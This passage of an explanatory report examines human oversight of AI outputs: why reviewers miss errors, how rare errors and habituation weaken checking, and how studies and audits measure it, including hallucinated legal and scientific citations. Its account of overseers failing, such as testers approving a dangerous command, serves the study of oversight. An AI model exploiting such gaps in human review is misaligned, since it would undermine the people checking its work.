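Many of the failures described so far would fall outside Article 14 even if they happened in the EU after those dates. The Act's list includes AI intended to help judges research the law, but not an ordinary chatbot that helps a lawyer draft a brief or a consultant format references. Where the article does apply, its requirement of awareness is modest. The physicians in the first Lahore trial had taken a course on AI and still did worse when given flawed advice.

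### Can a rule require oversight that people can't provide?

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies require. A government agency can then make a faulty system acceptable to the public by pointing to the official who has the final say. If that official misses an error, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

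Much of the evidence supports his premise. Radiologists followed wrong suggestions that contradicted the image in front of them, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Both groups had the formal power to say no but did not always use it.

One reply is that people can oversee some outputs well. When none of CORA's citations seemed to support its wrong answer, physicians who had started with the right answer nearly always kept it. A clerk with a legal database can find nearly every invented case. Oversight may also serve purposes other than catching errors, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). For example, a person who loses a benefit may want an official to hear their objection and answer for the decision, even if the official is no more accurate than the software.

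Green's proposal is compatible with this reply, since he would let agencies keep people in decisions. He wants agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, then get public approval before adopting the system. The disagreement is therefore largely about who must prove what. Article 14 requires providers to design for effective oversight, whereas Green would have the agency show that oversight works with the people who will do the job.

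Before approving a welfare system that will make thousands of decisions, it seems reasonable to require evidence that staff can catch its errors. An agency could put known errors into realistic cases and count how many its staff catch in the time they will have on the job. This requirement would do less to prevent failures like the one at West Midlands Police, where an employee apparently used a general-purpose assistant without authorisation, because nobody would have submitted that assistant for approval.

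### Who should take the blame?

In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over the system. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

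The opposing view is that professionals must take responsibility for what they sign. The judge in the Kansas patent case held that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry. The client and the court can't see how a brief was written, so a signature is useful to them only if the signer is accountable for the brief. If lawyers could blame ChatGPT, readers would learn very little from the signature, and careful lawyers would gain nothing from their care.

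The signature view is strongest where the signer could easily have checked. The Kansas drafter knew that he had used ChatGPT and could have looked up the cases before filing. Elish's idea fits better where the organisation made checking impractical. A code reviewer whose workload has more than tripled can't review every change as carefully as before, and the silver commander in Birmingham may not have known that an emailed claim came from Copilot. He could still have looked up the football fixture, though, so his case only partly fits Elish's idea.

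Blaming the signer alone can also weaken a firm's incentive to fix its process. If the firm keeps the savings from faster work while an employee takes the punishment for errors, it has little reason to pay for more review. Courts can punish both, as in the Chicago Housing Authority case, where the court fined the firm and one of its lawyers.

Punishing staff can't make them do a check that their organisation has made impossible. For example, if a hospital deletes the recording of an appointment before the doctor signs the AI's note, the doctor can't check the note against the recording.

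## How are these effects studied, and how reliable are the results?

To measure how often people miss an AI system's errors, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong. They can plant the errors themselves, but then they also decide how common the errors are and how hard they are to spot. They can instead study genuine errors in ordinary work, but nobody has a complete list of those, and the ones people missed are the hardest to find. Research methods differ in how they make this trade-off, so they suit different questions.

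| Method | What it can show | Main threat to validity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded-error trial | How often people catch a known error | Planted errors may be more common than real ones, or easier to spot | 30% of the suggestions that Dratsch's radiologists saw in the main test were wrong |
| Before-and-after reader study | Whether advice changes a person's answer | People might change their answer on a second look anyway | No group in the CORA experiment reconsidered its answers without CORA |
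| Field experiment | Whether a tool changes results at work | Serious outcomes are rare, and some errors never come to light | Treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the Kenyan trial, with or without the tool |
| Usage logs | What people do outside an experiment | Checks outside the software leave no record | Anthropic's chat records would miss a user who tested Claude's code elsewhere |
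| Surveys and interviews | What people believe, and the reasons they give | People describe their own habits inaccurately | Some of Ryser's respondents said they always verified output but accepted summaries uncritically |
| Case database | What kinds of error got through | It leaves out errors that nobody noticed | Charlotin generally lists a case only if a court found or implied reliance on hallucinated material |
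| Official investigation | How an error passed through one organisation | Witnesses may be mistaken or protect themselves | West Midlands' chief constable twice gave MPs the wrong source for the West Ham match |
| Simulated users | How a model responds to a chosen kind of message | Real people behave differently | Bean's simulated patients did far better than the real participants |

Planted errors can differ from real ones in size as well as number. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of 2-point errors, 41% of 3-point errors and 55% of 4-point errors. The researchers could have reported a much higher or lower detection rate for the same experts by planting errors of different sizes. Results also depend on who takes part, and in 45% of the studies that Raees and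 Papangelis reviewed, the task wasn't relevant to the participants' expertise.

The second-look problem also affects *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, in which 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after getting help from an LLM, all on the same day. A control group that answered twice without advice would show how many answers people correct just by looking at a case again.

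Recording people's first answers, which RAIR and RSR also require, still has a big advantage because it separates the errors caused by wrong advice from those people would have made anyway. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes comparing people's accuracy on the same cases before and after they see wrong advice. Suppose reviewers are right 50% of the time before the advice and 20% afterwards. They now get 80% of cases wrong, but the advice accounts for only 30 percentage points of that, since they were already getting 50% wrong.

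Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's advice may itself make them think harder. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how experiments that skip this step can instead compare people who saw the advice with a control group that didn't. If 40% of the control group disagrees with the AI and only 10% of the advised group does, the advice apparently led three-quarters of those who would have disagreed to agree. This comparison gives a rate for the group but can't show which people the advice swayed.

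Field experiments avoid these artificial conditions, but they can't easily count what people missed. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that a cancer missed in a screening trial stays unknown unless it shows up later. The Swedish MASAI trial followed women long enough to find some of these cancers. According to Sánchez, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screening rounds in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the other, so there was no sign that AI support led radiologists to miss more. Few employers could track missed errors in memos this way, because a wrong memo may never cause a visible problem.

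Simulations are much cheaper than studies of people. For *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers told an AI reviewer the true error rate in a set of drafts, and the reviewer checked more when the rate was higher. They acknowledge that this is not direct evidence about people, who seldom know the true error rate.

### Converting a trial result to a realistic error rate

Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time with right suggestions and 20% with wrong ones, so a wrong suggestion cost 60 percentage points of accuracy. The average loss depends on how common wrong suggestions are:

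average loss = share of suggestions that are wrong × loss from each wrong suggestion

In the trial, 30% of suggestions were wrong, so the average loss was 0.30 × 60 = 18 points. If a hospital's system were wrong 3% of the time and its radiologists were equally susceptible, the average loss would be 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 points.

A small average can still mean many errors. If a service with readers like these screened 100,000 mammograms a year, it would get 3,000 wrong suggestions, leading readers to assign about 1,800 extra wrong categories. Both losses are measured against a system that is always right, so they don't show whether the hospital would do better without AI.

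The conversion also assumes that radiologists are as likely to resist a wrong suggestion when one in 33 suggestions is wrong as when about one in three is. People generally miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Kunar describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did.

Experts at work show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms with known results, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Even then, only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read had cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one session and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15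 cancers missed in routine screening were found by all six.

Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how common cancer was. Radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% of healthy cases) than in the laboratory (27%). That difference could be due to chance, but it would fit with people wanting more evidence before they report something rare.

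These studies concern rare cancers, and their results may not apply to rare AI errors. But the evidence on automation is consistent with them. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable. Using several reviewers may not solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed more targets when targets were rare, and the pattern remained when researchers combined several people's answers.

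This can change the result only so much. If the radiologists' susceptibility to wrong suggestions were the same as in the trial, the average loss at a 3% error rate would be 1.8 points for the inexperienced and 1.1 for the very experienced. If they followed every wrong suggestion, their accuracy on those cases would be zero, and the average losses would be 2.4 and 2.5 points. So even if a trial with many errors underestimates the average loss in practice, that loss is unlikely to be huge, but the trial could make experience look more protective than it is.

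### What a count of cases leaves out

Counts of AI errors in court don't give an error rate, because they don't include the number of filings in which an error could have occurred. In 114 court cases analysed by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, plaintiffs were responsible for 56.1% of the filings with hallucinations and defendants for 30.7%. This doesn't show that plaintiffs are more careless, since they may file more documents or use AI for more of them.

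A rise in the number of cases is just as hard to interpret. Suppose lawyers and litigants make 100,000 filings a year and use AI for 10% of them. Fake citations appear in 5% of those 10,000 drafts, or 500. The filers catch 60% of the bad drafts, so 200 reach the courts, which notice and record half. The count for the year is 100. It would double if AI use rose to 20% of filings, if fake citations appeared in 10% of AI drafts, if filers caught only 20% of the bad drafts, or if courts noticed and recorded all of those that reached them.

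| What changes | Filings with fake citations | Recorded cases | Data that would show the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 100 | |
| Filers use AI twice as often | 400 | 200 | Disclosure of AI use in a random sample of filings |
| The models put fakes in twice as many drafts | 400 | 200 | The same prompts given to each new model |
| Filers miss 80% of bad drafts instead of 40% | 400 | 200 | Saved drafts compared with the filed versions |
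| Courts notice all the fakes instead of half | 200 | 200 | A full citation check on a random sample of filings |

In the last row, no more fakes reach the court than before, and the higher count is good news.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The hallucination rate fell greatly after GPT-3.5 but rose again to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. OpenAI has since released newer models, and paid versions may do better.

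The newer models in the test also gave more citations per document. If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has a 49% chance of at least one error, and a brief with 20 has a 74% chance. The number of briefs with errors could therefore rise even if the error rate per citation stayed the same.

Fully checking a random sample of filings also looks feasible. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with access to legal databases and the web. It caught every nonexistent case, but only 18.2% of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

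Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) have already done this kind of audit for scientific papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, they searched databases of published work for 111 million references. The share they couldn't find was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and then rose. They treat the excess over the earlier level as hallucinated. That excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint site arXiv by August 2025 and 0.27% in a large collection of published biomedical papers.

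An estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references got past arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. Among biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises another audit, which found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. Growth in the number of papers can't explain the rise, because these are rates, and neither can better detection by journals, because the auditors found the references themselves. The rise could come from more use of AI, more errors by the models or less checking by authors. Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated references in fields whose papers showed more signs of AI writing, which suggests that wider use of AI explains at least part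 of the rise they measured.

Most AI errors are less clear-cut than a nonexistent reference. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical notes in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. A hospital that switched from clinicians to an automated reviewer could therefore record errors in about four times as many notes, even if the notes hadn't changed.

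### What happens when people keep using the tool

Many experiments last only a session or two, so they measure how people treat a tool they hardly know. Over several months, people may come to trust it too much, start ignoring it or learn where it fails. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

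They define four estimands, the exact quantities a study sets out to estimate. These results are from an invented trial that measures doctors' accuracy in its sixth month.

| Doctors' access to the tool | Accuracy in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Get it today for the first time | 80% |
| Have had it throughout | 74% |
| Had it until today | 66% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain for first-time users, which is 10 points. The *habituation effect* is the difference between long-term and first-time users, a loss of 6 points. Adding the two gives the *global effect* of always having the tool compared with never having it, a gain of 4 points. The *skilling effect* compares doctors who have just lost the tool with those who never had it. It is a loss of 4 points here, so the doctors have become worse at working alone.

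A one-day experiment would show a gain of 10 points, and a six-month trial that compared only the first and third groups would show a gain of 4. Neither would reveal the loss of skill. The Polish colonoscopy study looked for such a loss by comparing the same doctors before and after they started using AI. To estimate the skilling effect, it would also have needed data from the same months on similar doctors who never used AI.

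Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial, which they call a stepped double wedge, that can estimate all four effects. Some people always have the tool, some never do, some start using it at staggered times and others stop at staggered times.

A common alternative switches the tool on or off at random for each decision. If it is on half the time, people get only half the practice with it that they would get in full use. Suppose that in full use, people gradually become 20 points more likely to agree with a tool that is right on 90% of yes-or-no decisions. This adds 16 points to their accuracy (0.2 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1). With the tool on half the time, the gain is only about 8 points, so the trial underestimates the benefit of full use. Wang and Baiocchi call this growing agreement automation bias. In their model, it improves decisions on average because the tool is usually right, although people also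 accept more of its errors.

The double wedge needs many participants. In simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the global effect more accurately than the alternative only when there were enough decision-makers. It needed at least about 175 when the bias was strong and about 3,678 when it was weak. The two Lahore trials had 44 and 72 physicians.

The design also assumes that the tool gives a single recommendation and stays the same throughout the trial, but LLMs write long answers that depend on the prompt, and they can adapt to the user. It further assumes that participants don't influence one another, which is unlikely among colleagues who swap tips about the same chatbot.

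People can also adapt within a single session. Liu reanalysed a chess experiment in which the AI's advice suddenly got worse. Players' performance fell sharply and then partly recovered. An average over the whole session would have hidden both changes. Only ten trials followed the drop in advice quality, too few to show whether the players would have recovered fully.

### How to test a review arrangement directly

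A large firm could test whether one named checker catches more errors than several reviewers who share the job. It would randomly assign 30 teams to each arrangement. For six months, researchers would plant a serious error in 1% of the AI-written drafts, without announcing when. Someone outside the teams would keep a list of the planted errors and stop any that passed review from leaving the firm.

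If each team handled 1,200 documents, there would be 12 planted errors per team and 360 per arrangement. Suppose reviewers who share the job catch 60% of them and named checkers catch 75%. If differences between teams account for about a tenth of the variation in catching errors, the 95% interval for the 15-point gain would run from about 5 to 25 points. The trial could therefore show that the arrangement matters, but would give only a rough estimate of how much.

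The researchers would also record the time spent on review and the number of correct documents that reviewers rejected. Liu found in data from an art experiment that people who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. The researchers would compare the first month with the last to see whether the named checkers became less careful once the routine was familiar.

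Losses would be much harder to measure. The planted errors are removed before they can cause any, so the researchers would have to track refunds, missed deadlines and complaints that resulted from real errors. If 0.5% of the drafts contained a real serious error, there would be 180 such errors under each arrangement. At the same detection rates, 72 would go undetected under shared review and 45 under named checkers. If one in five of those caused a recorded loss within a year, the researchers would be comparing about 14 losses with 9, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. They would need many more firms or several years of data.

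Evans and colleagues show that researchers can ethically plant cases in real work. The radiologists consented to the study, and a hospital ethics board approved it. The researchers gave the planted mammograms fictitious names and records and kept them out of official reports. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal final report on it. None of the radiologists in the clinical phase reported recognising a planted case.

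A firm could use fictitious client files in the same way, though reviewers who know their clients might realise the files are fake. Leaving out documents such as court filings would be safer, because a planted citation that someone forgot to remove could mislead a judge.

Staff would need to agree in advance to receive planted errors at unknown times, and knowing this might make them more careful. If the effect were equal under both arrangements, the comparison would still be fair, but the detection rates would be higher than in ordinary work. Anyone who caught a planted error might warn colleagues, so it would be better to randomise whole offices than teams that share a corridor.

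Managers might want to see which errors each employee missed, so staff would have good reason to refuse to take part unless the researchers kept individual results from managers. The firm might not want a written record of its error rate that a client could use in a lawsuit. And if the researchers found a real error in a document the firm had already sent out, they would have to tell the firm in time to fix it, even though this might prevent a loss the study was meant to measure.
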